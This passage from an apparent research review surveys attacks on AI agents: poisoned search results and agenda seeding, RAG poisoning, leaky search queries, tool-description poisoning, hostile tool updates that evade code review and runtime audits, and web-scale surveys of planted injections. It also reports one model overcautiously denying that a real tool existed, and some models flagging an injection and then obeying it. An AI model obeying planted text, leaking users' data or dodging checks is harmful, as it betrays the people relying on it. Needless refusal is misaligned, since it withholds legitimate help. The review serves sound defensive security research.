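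Agreement between sources had a particularly strong effect. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three when the sources looked different. Repeating one source three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages up or down the list. The model seems to have treated different-looking sources as independent, although one person can create a fake institute, news story and forum post in an afternoon.

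A score of zero in 264 cases is strong evidence about these attacks, but the true rate on similar cases could still be about 1%. The researchers used the same attack texts on every model, whereas a determined attacker would tailor them. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of its judgments against those of a model from another company and found complete agreement.

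Counting only outright recommendations understates the attacker's influence. Three sources that cited one another still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim in 15.0% of the cases where they failed to win a recommendation. Results also depend on the software around the model. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, raised the fake institution's success rate by 31.8 percentage points, while two other models became more resistant to it in the same software, so an office cannot assume that a model's published score will hold for the assistant built on it.

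In a smaller test, the agents had to recommend a skill to install for tasks such as managing an inbox or running a payroll. Three planted sources promoted a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.4-mini had seemed almost immune when the attacker was promoting ordinary products, so a model's resistance in one subject is weak evidence of its resistance in another. Claude was also overcautious when the search results were genuine. In ten such scenarios about OpenClaw skills, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill existed.

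### One page or many

Agents that follow up and cross-check their searches often read enough honest material to dilute a single planted page, according to Luo and colleagues' account of Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack by Li, Zhao and colleagues. Attacks succeed markedly more often if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every query and make the entries support one another, because the agent then finds the attacker's entries when it looks for confirmation. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of entries added per round of searching, not by the total number of pages planted.

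Breadcrumbing assumes a strong attacker who can make a page appear in every list of search results. A compromised search service could do this, as could a company that sells advertising slots to anyone, but a person who only publishes web pages could not. Such a person can still benefit from coordinating several pages. *EcoGEO* (2026), which examined how website owners can win product recommendations from search agents, reports that several pages worked better than one, that linking them into a coordinated set worked better still, and that polishing a single page brought no consistent gain.

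*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) held the number of planted pages constant to isolate the effect of coordination among them. It used the same questions and clean pages under four conditions, one with no planted pages and three with equal numbers of planted pages at different levels of sophistication. The levels ranged from isolated fakes to pages that cited and confirmed one another. Luo and colleagues report that the collection held 72,039 clean pages and 770 planted ones, about 1% of the total. Across ten agents, mutual confirmation made suspicious evidence harder to recognize. The agents checked more when prompted to verify, but rarely dropped a claim they had already accepted.

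Luo and colleagues then tested an attack that changes the question and leaves the honest evidence alone. They invented products in 20 categories, such as portable power stations, and made one product in each category clearly the best. The attacker could publish three pages and wanted agents to choose the third-best product. Pages that only called it the best had almost no effect. Agents read them in every run and cited them in nearly all, but made the product their top choice in 0% of runs, or 6% when there were fewer honest pages. Adding a sentence addressed to AI assistants did no better, at 5% and 1%.

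The more effective approach, which the researchers call agenda seeding, began with a sensible buying guide that agreed with the consensus and never mentioned the attacker's product. The guide introduced a made-up measure of quality and said that most reviews overlooked it. The other two pages reported that the attacker's product led on that measure. In most runs the agents searched for the new measure by name, and they chose the attacker's product in 16% of runs, or 28% where honest pages were scarce. An injection detector flagged none of the pages. Telling the agents to distrust poorly supported claims cut the average attack success rate for two of the three models from 20.0% to 8.8%, but it also made them miss the right answer in 13.8% of runs with no attack.

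These results come from a simple agent that the researchers built and a collection of only 360 honest pages, where three planted pages are easy to find. Results also differed greatly among the three models. When honest pages were scarce, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%, although the invented measure appeared in every DeepSeek report.

An attacker may not need to make false statements. In *Lazy Grounding*, a 2026 study cited by Luo and colleagues, true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

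### Getting planted text retrieved

Researchers first studied planted text in document stores. According to PoisonedRAG, published by Zou, Geng and colleagues in 2024, an attack succeeds only if the search returns the planted text for the target question and the model answers from it. In stores holding millions of texts, planting five per question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. But the attacker could write to the store and knew the question in advance, and the system searched only once. When an agent writes and rewrites its own queries, the attacker knows much less about what it will search for.

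Later work suggests that rewriting the question is a weak defence. Luo and colleagues report that the system still reliably retrieved the documents in *InceptionRAG* (2026) after rewording the question. They also describe an attack that exploits rewriting. One document matches the first search, another prompts a particular follow-up query, and that query retrieves a third document containing false evidence. The third document need not resemble anything the user asked.

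Poisoned documents are less effective when they compete with many clean ones. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that about 80% of queries returned the attacker's chosen answer in controlled tests, compared with nearly 25% when the agent searched among more than 100,000 clean documents. The risk to a firm's own index also depends on who can add to it. If the index takes in customers' attachments or job applications, strangers can add documents to it much as they can send mail to a mailbox.

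On the open web, an attacker can edit a page that already ranks highly instead of trying to get a new one ranked. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the agents retrieved a few of those pages repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

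The researchers simulated adding a short comment to one such page by altering the search response on its way to the agent, without changing the real page. As few as 13 words promoting an invented restaurant or product could get it into the agent's report. The altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and the abstract says that 38% to 51% of reports cited it. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues define the second range as the share of reports that named the invented product when the page had reached the agent. On that reading, the rate across all runs is between 22% and 39%.

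This seems to contradict the finding that agents dilute a single page because the experiments tested different things. A comment on a popular page benefits from the page's ranking and appears in many searches. The attack also has a lower bar for success. In one example, the invented restaurant only had to appear in a list of real ones, whereas agenda seeding counted only first place. Agents can cite planted pages in nearly every bibliography without being persuaded by them, so a citation rate is a poor measure of how often an agent changes its conclusion.

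A real attack would be harder than the 13 words suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages by watching the agents' own searches, while a real attacker would have to guess them using an ordinary search engine. A moderator might also delete a real comment before any agent read it. They did not attack commercial products, because that would have exposed the public to false claims, but they found that 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research were open pages of this kind.

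### What an agent's queries reveal

An agent's searches also send information out, even when none of the pages it reads are malicious. A week of the office assistant's queries could show the search company which contracts are up for renewal. Lawyers and intelligence analysts use the term "mosaic effect" when pieces of information that seem harmless separately reveal something in combination.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's web queries reveal private information, using 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine private company documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one becomes part of the next. In one example, an agent searches twice for a fictional grocer's growth in online traffic, finds the figure of 15% in a private file, and then searches the web for something else that involves 15%. An observer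 who sees only the three queries can work out the grocer's growth. The researchers gave a language model the full list of an agent's web queries and counted a leak if the model could state a private fact or answer a question about one, at least in part.

By this measure, an agent running on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of tasks. Asking the untrained model to protect private information lowered leakage only to 25.5%. Training it to do the research better raised task completion from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because it learned to search more. Training that also penalized revealing queries reduced leakage to 6.5%, with 58.1% of tasks completed. That agent still made more web searches than the untrained one, but it named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%.

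Gurung and colleagues call this a stress test because the tasks are designed to encourage leaks and the observer sees every query from one task in order, with no other traffic mixed in. They trained only small models, and none of the six they compared was a leading commercial one. However, their usual observer was not the best available. On the same 100 tasks, it found leaks from the untrained agent in 38.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52.0%. A search company that keeps its logs could reanalyze them later with a better model.

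An observer may be able to infer private information without reading an agent's queries. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jeong and colleagues, who inferred hidden prompts and user characteristics from the sequence of websites an agent visited and the timing and size of its traffic. Attackers can also cause such leaks by planting instructions, as researchers have shown in experiments. Researchers have found similar flaws, including EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, in commercial assistants.

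### From success rates to risk

An attack success rate is a conditional probability. The chance of harm in use is roughly

P(someone tries) × P(the agent receives the text | someone tries) × P(the model accepts it | the agent receives it) × P(harm follows | the model accepts it)

The experiments mostly measure the third term, and some measure part of the second.

| Test | What the attacker starts with | What a real attacker would still need |
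|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | The right to send mail, many attempts, and a report on each | A way to rehearse against the same assistant |
| Dong and colleagues | One page in the first set of search results | A page that ranks highly for the user's question |
| Chen and colleagues | One or three of the ten search results | High rankings for up to three pages at once |
| Breadcrumbing | One entry in the results of every query | Control of a search service, or of part of its results |
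| Agenda seeding | Three pages in a small collection | Rankings on the open web |
| Zhang and colleagues | A comment on a page that agents are known to retrieve | A good guess at the page, and a comment that survives moderation |
| PoisonedRAG | Write access to the store, and the question | Both of these |
| Gurung and colleagues | Every query from one task, in order | Access to the search company's logs or the network |

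Suppose an office's agent runs 26,000 searches a year and, for illustration, one in 1,000 returns a page as misleading as those in the SafeSearch test. The agent would encounter 26 such pages a year. At the highest failure rate, 90.5%, it would give about 24 bad answers a year, and at 4.6% about one. If only one search in 100,000 returned such a page, it would give about one bad answer every four years at the higher rate and one every 84 years at the lower. In both cases, the choice of model and search method together changes the number of bad answers about twentyfold, but the size of the risk also depends on how common hostile pages are, which only surveys of the public web can estimate.

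The published rates can also understate the risk to a particular victim. Dong and colleagues put their page last in the list, showed it only once, and did not tell its author to be persuasive. An attacker targeting one firm can study its habits, send several messages, and try again after each failure. Even a page that fools only one agent in a hundred can work for an attacker with no particular target, given enough time for many agents to read it.

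None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed planted content and followed it all the way through a commercial deep-research service, largely because such a test could mislead real users. None gave the attacker control of the search API, the page-fetching service or the tool server itself.

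## Experiments with compromised tools

A hostile tool server's tool descriptions enter the model's input once the agent connects, without the agent having to open an email or find a page through search. If the office runs the server on its own machines, the server's code runs there too. The hard part for the attacker is persuading someone to install the tool or taking over one that people already use. Most experiments start after the attacker has done this and measure what the tool can then do.

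Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, sort such attacks by when the hostile part arrives and how it acts.

| | Acts directly in code | Acts through the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile when first installed | The tool does harm whenever it runs | The tool's description contains instructions that the model follows |
| Hostile after an update | A harmless tool gains harmful code in a later version | A harmless tool's description changes after approval |

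A review before installation can catch only the attacks in the top row, and a model can refuse only those in the right-hand column.

### Poisoned descriptions

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's description. In April 2025 the company's researchers connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a server that advertised only a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private SSH key and a file that often holds credentials for other tool servers, and to pass the contents to the tool in a spare parameter. The agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

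In a second demonstration, the same agent also had a trusted tool for sending mail. The attacker had written in the hostile adding tool's description that all mail had to go to the attacker's address, and the agent sent it there even when the user named someone else. The agent never called the adding tool, so a log of tool calls would have listed only the trusted mail tool. Invariant Labs also warned that a server could change a tool's description after the user had approved it, which it called a "rug pull". The demonstrations covered only one product and did not include success rates.

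In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). Twenty-six of the attacks put instructions in a tool's description, and the rest used other text from the server, such as parameter descriptions and tool results. The overall success rate was 22.9%, with an attack usually counted as successful once the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. A planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of the successes, although many of the hostile tools only recorded the call and could not have sent anything on.

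Failure rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed 43.7% of its tests, while Mistral Large 2 failed only 21.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed just ten tests, but in four of them it described the attacker's text as a prompt injection and then made the call it requested anyway. Every model faced the same attacks, which came from published techniques, so some low rates may reflect training on similar examples.

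The choice of framework usually mattered much less. Nine of the 12 frameworks had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked descriptions on purpose. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the calls specified in hostile descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple pattern-matching scanner, which rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

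Four organizations received five reports of the problem and rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the tool server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. This argument has some force for a server on the user's own machine, because whoever controls its code can steal files without manipulating a model. It is much weaker for a remote server, which may be able to reach an office's customer records only through the agent.

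### Code that is hostile from the start

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, divide the attacks a malicious MCP server can carry out into 12 categories. Three concern the server as a whole: its name and description, the launch settings users copy, and the code that runs when it starts. Each of the other nine corrupts the description, code or output of a tool, data resource or ready-made prompt, the three things a server can offer.

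The researchers built a malicious server for each category and tested ten of the servers on up to ten pairings of a model with a host application, 15 times per pairing. All four servers that relied on hostile code succeeded every time. So did one with dangerous launch settings and one that returned hostile tool output. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, but with GPT-4o they never worked in Cursor and always worked in fast-agent, an open-source framework. Giving fast-agent Cursor's system prompt reduced the rate from 100% to 6.7%.

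All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for misleading text are a poor guide to the rates for current models. The results for hostile code are much less outdated, because the code did not rely on the model to do damage. They are also less surprising, since the user had agreed to run the program.

Zhao and colleagues then generated 120 malicious servers, ten per category, and ran two open-source scanners on them. mcp-scan, which mainly checks tool descriptions, detected four of the 120. It must start a server to scan it, which gives hostile startup code a chance to run. AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model read the source code, detected all ten servers with hostile startup code and seven of the ten with hostile tool code, but only four with poisoned tool descriptions and two with hostile tool output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. The servers recombined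 a small pool of parts, including only ten malicious tools, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested scanners on a larger and more varied collection. They had language models write 1,300 small malicious tools covering 13 behaviours, such as stealing credentials, adding false records to the agent's memory and encrypting its files. The models' safety training did not prevent this, and the commercial models cost $0.013 to $0.033 per working tool. They also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools, at points where it would always run. All 130 of the altered tools that they ran by hand still did their advertised jobs.

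VirusTotal, a service that pools many antivirus scanners, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every behaviour. Cisco's MCP Scanner rarely flagged harmless code, but missed between 9.5% and 100% of the altered tools, depending on the behaviour. Treating a tool as hostile if any of six scanners flagged it caught about 92% of the altered tools, but also flagged about two-thirds of 1,147 harmless code repositories. At those rates, if one tool in 100 were hostile, only about one alarm in 70 would be genuine.

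### A harmless version first

Kan and colleagues studied attacks that deliver harmful code in a tool update, exploiting what they call the "tool update gap". The attacker first publishes a tool that does only what is advertised. A user or reviewer examines it, and the agent framework stores permission for it to run. Later the attacker releases a harmful version with the same name, description and input format, and the framework loads it under the old permission.

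When the agent next calls the tool for an ordinary task, the added code runs inside the tool's process, with the same access to files and the network. The tool still returns the correct result, even if the theft fails, because the attacker's code catches its own errors. The model's context contains only one normal call and one normal answer. Asking the user to approve each call would not help, because the user would be approving the request, not the code that carries it out.

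A real attack used this method through the postmark-mcp package. Such changes can easily be mistaken for ordinary maintenance, since *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 40.6% of the servers with several versions in the public MCP registry had silently changed what they advertise.

Kan and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In the main experiment, agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash used a tool to tidy text. After an update, the tool also tried to send a dummy credential file to a test server, place an order through a test API, or overwrite a research note. The researchers checked the servers and files for these effects instead of relying on the agent's account. They also added an AI review of each tool's code before first use, which the frameworks do not have by default, but did not repeat the review after the update.

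The hostile update succeeded in 2,098 of 2,100 tasks, and the agent still delivered the correct text in 2,092. When the researchers submitted the same code for first installation, the review never cleared it, so it never ran. Instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 2.9% of tasks when present from the start and in 20.2% when added in an update. The paper's headline figures, which appear to include runs on other models, are 97.6% for attack success and 95.9% for completed tasks. By those figures, the hostile update's success rate was 85.1 percentage points higher than that of the strongest prompt-injection baseline.

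That baseline varied between frameworks. With the same model, Claude Code made the extra call specified in the injected instructions in 297 of 300 tasks, while OpenCode never made it. The baseline also understates the damage. In the test with the research note, injected instructions led the agent to overwrite the file in 42.4% of tasks, but the researchers counted only the 14.4% in which it wrote the attacker's exact text.

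All these rates apply only when the attacker already controls the tool's release channel, perhaps as its author or through a maintainer's stolen account. They do not measure how often such a compromise occurs. The researchers also wrote the tools and switched versions themselves, so the tests do not show how quickly real users would adopt a malicious release.

Under these assumptions, a success rate near 100% is unsurprising, because a tool's code runs whenever the agent calls the tool. The attack failed mainly when the agent misused the tool. In one set of tests with a tool for spreadsheet data, 33 calls contained malformed input, and neither the task nor the attack went ahead. The more informative result is that all seven frameworks let new code run under the permission they had given to the old code. An attacker gains from waiting for an update only if someone reviews tools before installing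 them. An office that never reviews tools is just as exposed to one that is hostile from the first day.

### Checking the update itself

The researchers next applied several checks to the updated version. They ran some of these on both readable code and code they had scrambled with PyArmor, a product that makes Python programs hard to read.

| Check | Hostile updates caught | Harmless updates wrongly caught |
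|---|---|---|
| File similarity, strict limit | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, loose limit | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |
| AI code review, readable code | 98.3% | 0 of 100 |
| AI code review, scrambled code | 6.7% | 7 of 100 |
| SkillFortify, readable code | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| SkillFortify, scrambled code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector, readable code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector, scrambled code | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
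| Runtime audit | 30 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| Runtime audit, code that detects the test | 0 of 10 runs | Not tested |

Pinning, the strictest integrity check, blocks every hostile update, but it also blocks every repair until someone approves it. The similarity check was meant as a compromise and accepted a new file if it was close enough to the old one. It worked poorly because a small change can do great harm. Two of the three hostile updates altered the file less than ordinary new features did. In a separate test on code from GitHub's tool server, a hostile change had a distance of 3 from the original, while the harmless updates in the main test ranged from 1 to 221.

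AI code review worked well until the researchers scrambled the code. The attack then succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. A reviewer can't treat all scrambled code as hostile, because some companies scramble their code to protect their products. In a smaller test with readable code, the AI reviewer blocked 14 of 15 attacks when it received the whole file, but none when it received only the first 2,000 characters.

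SkillFortify and SkillSpector, two scanners for packaged skills, did not distinguish attacks from maintenance. SkillFortify rejected all readable code and accepted all scrambled code, while SkillSpector did the reverse. The 98.3% figure for AI review of readable code is probably close to a best case, since it comes from only three attacks. Hu and colleagues covered 13 behaviours, some of which escaped most scanners even in readable code.

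A runtime audit runs the tool in isolation and records what it does, so scrambling the code made no difference. However, an audit can detect only behaviour that occurs during the test. Kan and colleagues wrote a version of the tool that recognized their test environment from its user-account settings and did nothing harmful there. It passed all ten audits but caused harm in all ten ordinary runs. The AI reviewer rejected this version when its code was readable but accepted it when the code was scrambled, so the scrambled version passed both checks.

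In a test with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average and cost about $0.007 in model fees, while a code review took 18 seconds and cost $0.005. Kan and colleagues consider the extra time and expense a drawback. An office with a few dozen tools would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter more to a registry that had to test every release under many conditions.

Most of these checks fail when a tool runs on a remote server. The supplier of the office's mail tool can change the tool's code at any time without sending the office a new file to compare, scan or run in isolation. Hu and colleagues note that static analysis of code is impossible when a tool is available only as an outside API.

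### Why resistant models don't stop hostile code

A model's input includes a tool's name, description, input format and results. The model can refuse a malicious instruction in any of them, and the best models now nearly always do. But the input normally doesn't include the tool's code, so the model can't refuse an attack hidden there. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% failure rate therefore covers only attacks that reach it as text.

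The clearest evidence comes from tests that used both kinds of attack on the same model. When Kan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking mode on, injected instructions failed in every task on all seven frameworks, while hostile updates succeeded in 80% to 100% of tasks, depending on the framework. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast with GPT-4o in Cursor, where poisoned descriptions always failed and hostile code always succeeded.

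Better models may not stop every attack on how an agent discovers its tools. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines WebMCP, a system that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. Two attacks based on misleading descriptions succeeded less often against three newer models than against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with average success falling from 74% to 59% for one and from 35% to 17% for the other. Two attacks that exploited the way pages register tools still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

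A model can limit the harm somewhat by calling fewer tools and giving them less data, but hostile startup code runs before any call. Restricting what the tool's process can access is more effective. A text-tidying tool that cannot open credential files or reach the internet cannot steal credentials, whatever its next version contains. Kan and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact code that was reviewed, and having software outside the model block any operation beyond the tool's stated function. The office can do neither for a mail tool that runs on the supplier's machines. There, it can restrict only the access token it grants and the data its agent sends.

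## Surveys of public web pages, tool servers and skills

Most of the experiments begin with a hostile page or tool already in place, so they can't show how often an agent would encounter one. To find out, researchers have surveyed archives of web pages, servers that offer tools, and registries of skills. These surveys are good at measuring how many suspicious instructions and flaws are present, but not all of these can be exploited, and attackers may not have used the ones that can. Some surveys also test exploitability, but almost none record harm, because a victim's losses don't appear in a web archive or a code repository.

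### Instructions planted in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). A software search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials, news articles and sample code about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, reviewed pages by hand, and kept only text that served as an instruction to an AI system, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

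They then queried Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They searched these services specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can show how common injections are. In that data, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained an injection.

However, agents don't read pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which probably appear disproportionately often in search results. They were most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, and an assistant checking the new name of a small haulage company may well end up on a less popular site. Even among popular sites, job boards, shopping sites and web hosts had higher rates.

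Page counts also overstate the number of people involved. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and 540 pages on one host carry the same demand that AI systems treat that host as the authoritative source. In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6% of the injections came from the site's operator, 17.6% from outside contributors to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, and 1.8% from users' comments and similar posts.

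The researchers inferred the aim of each injection from its wording. Some had more than one aim, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
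| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Many of the rest seem to come from site owners who want to deter programs that collect their content. If the office assistant read one of these injections and its model followed it, the assistant would most likely give a useless answer rather than leak a file.

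Few human visitors would notice these injections. About 70% are in places that browsers never display, and more than half are in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a web server sends ahead of the page. An agent that gives its model only the text of a page would not pass on instructions in headers. When the researchers reloaded the pages with injections in ordinary page elements, only 236 of those 4,608 injections were visible. Page authors had hidden 2,703 with methods such as tiny type or text that matched the background, and 1,583 were gone. Even so, most injections last a long time. Among pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then.

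### How models responded to them

To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari's team drew 100 different ones from the collection and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed hidden instructions more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of trials) than as HTML code (1.1%), a structured snapshot (1.1%) or the server's complete response (0.2%). Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so it looks like any other sentence on the page. But the lower rate for HTML partly reflects failed trials. About a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the complete-response trials ended in errors because the input was too long for some models.

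Small models given plain text followed the injected instructions most often, in 8.0% of trials. Commercial models with undisclosed designs followed them in only 5 of 800 trials across all formats. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

As a rough estimate from these rates and the page counts, an agent that read a million random pages from the archive would meet about eight with injections, and even a small model reading plain text would obey fewer than one on average. Obeying here means altering a summary, and some changes were harmless, such as switching to German. The models had no tools, so the trials don't show whether an agent would have gone on to open a file or send a message.

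The estimate covers only attacks the search could detect. A phrase list misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, in code or in pictures, and probably most of those in other languages. Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show one page to an archive and another to an agent. The most serious gap is false evidence, which the survey missed because it contains no telltale phrase. False evidence worked far better than hidden instructions in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so it may now be the strongest kind of attack and hidden instructions the weakest.

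### Google's scan of the same archive

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. The archive provides 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums, including their comment sections. It left social media for a separate study, although it had seen injections there too.

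Google's researchers searched for known patterns, then used Gemini, the company's language model, and human reviewers to remove false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining results were harmless pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimization, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. As in the other survey, much of the raw material consisted of research papers and educational posts about prompt injection.

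Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but two dates are too few to establish a trend, and part of the rise could reflect a larger monthly collection unless Google adjusted for that. The starting level matters more than the rise, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google did not estimate how common injections are. If injections were very rare before a 32% rise, they are still very rare. The snapshot by Khodayari and colleagues was taken just before this period, so it probably understates the current number.

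Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that a small number of injections tried to make an AI system send data. One was an instruction to email a machine's password file and the contents of its SSH folder. Google did not find a significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale.

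That conclusion is reasonable for public pages that anyone can archive. It is weaker for targeted attacks, because someone who wants one firm's data can email malicious instructions to that firm and has no reason to post them on a public website. Both surveys found that attempted theft was rare and mostly simple, and neither looked for agents that had obeyed the instructions.

### Tool servers that are dangerous in combination

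Attackers can use a tool server to steal data even if the server contains nothing hostile. *Parasites in the Toolchain* surveys 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, drawn from two public directories and an open-source list. It includes only servers that a user can launch with a single packaged command. The researchers used a language model to judge, from each tool's description, whether the tool could perform one of the three steps in a data theft: taking in outside text, reading private data, or sending data out.

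This step flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers had Cursor run the flagged tools, and three reviewers checked the records. They confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools), which belonged to 370 servers (27.2% of all servers). A confirmed capability is not in itself a flaw, since a tool may need it to work, as a mail tool needs to send mail.

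The census found 128 servers that could take in outside text, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out. Fewer than ten had more than one of these capabilities, and only two had all three. A reviewer who examined the servers one at a time would therefore approve nearly all of them. By the path count used earlier, though, there are about 1.9 million ways to combine one server of each kind.

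If an office picked servers at random from the census, the chance of getting all three capabilities would be about 5% with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. In practice, people pick servers that work well together, and a web reader, a file reader and a mail sender make an obvious set.

The count of two is also almost certainly too low. The census lists 54 servers for communication and email but records only three as taking in outside text and 20 as sending data out, though such servers exist to do both. This is probably because the researchers couldn't run many of them properly. About 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to open, and others needed elaborate supporting software or didn't work reliably. In the study's attack tests, a single Microsoft 365 server supplied all three capabilities.

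Those tests used ten chains of three tools each, and nine of the chains spanned more than one server. The researchers planted an instruction in an email or on a web page, then gave the agent a routine request that led it to that email or page. Cursor acted without human approval. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 attempts, and nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a catalogue of music collections. The researchers suggest it failed because the model had no natural reason to use them together.

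The researchers also tested seven models in five applications on one chain of tool calls, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file's contents through Gmail. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked the file in 75 attempts each. DeepSeek-R1 leaked it in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The finding about how capabilities are spread across servers is more durable, because a better model doesn't change what the tools can do.

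### Live servers on the internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers that anyone on the internet can contact, whereas the census downloaded servers and ran them on one machine. A program called Petrel gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including software registries and public records of web certificates. It sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and counted the server as confirmed if it gave a valid reply. Four runs between July 15 and July 24, 2026, confirmed 640 different servers.

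A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them for known kinds of weakness by sending requests designed to reveal a flaw without doing damage. Padilla checked the stronger findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories. One concerned a document-search server that passed queries to its database unfiltered, so a crafted query returned much more than it should. Another server fetched any address it received, apparently including an internal one from which cloud machines can obtain credentials. Padilla inferred the internal access from a response time of 11.9 seconds, compared with the usual 0.3, and retrieved no credentials.

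This is stronger evidence of exploitability than a scan of source code can give, since the flaws were open on working servers. It is also relevant to the chance that an attacker takes over a given service, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that chance. Padilla did not look for signs that anyone else had found the flaws, and a flaw that an attacker could use in July may attract no attackers by December.

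In the audit, 380 of the 414 tested servers, or 91.8%, did not use OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some required other credentials, such as an API key. A better measure of open access comes from the third run, in which 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential. The way Padilla chose servers also favours a high figure, because those that rejected every probe dropped out of the tests. Padilla says that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement.

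Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands for anyone who asked. The owner of any tool that works as described has given the public control of a machine. However, the count relies mostly on the tools' names and descriptions, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands.

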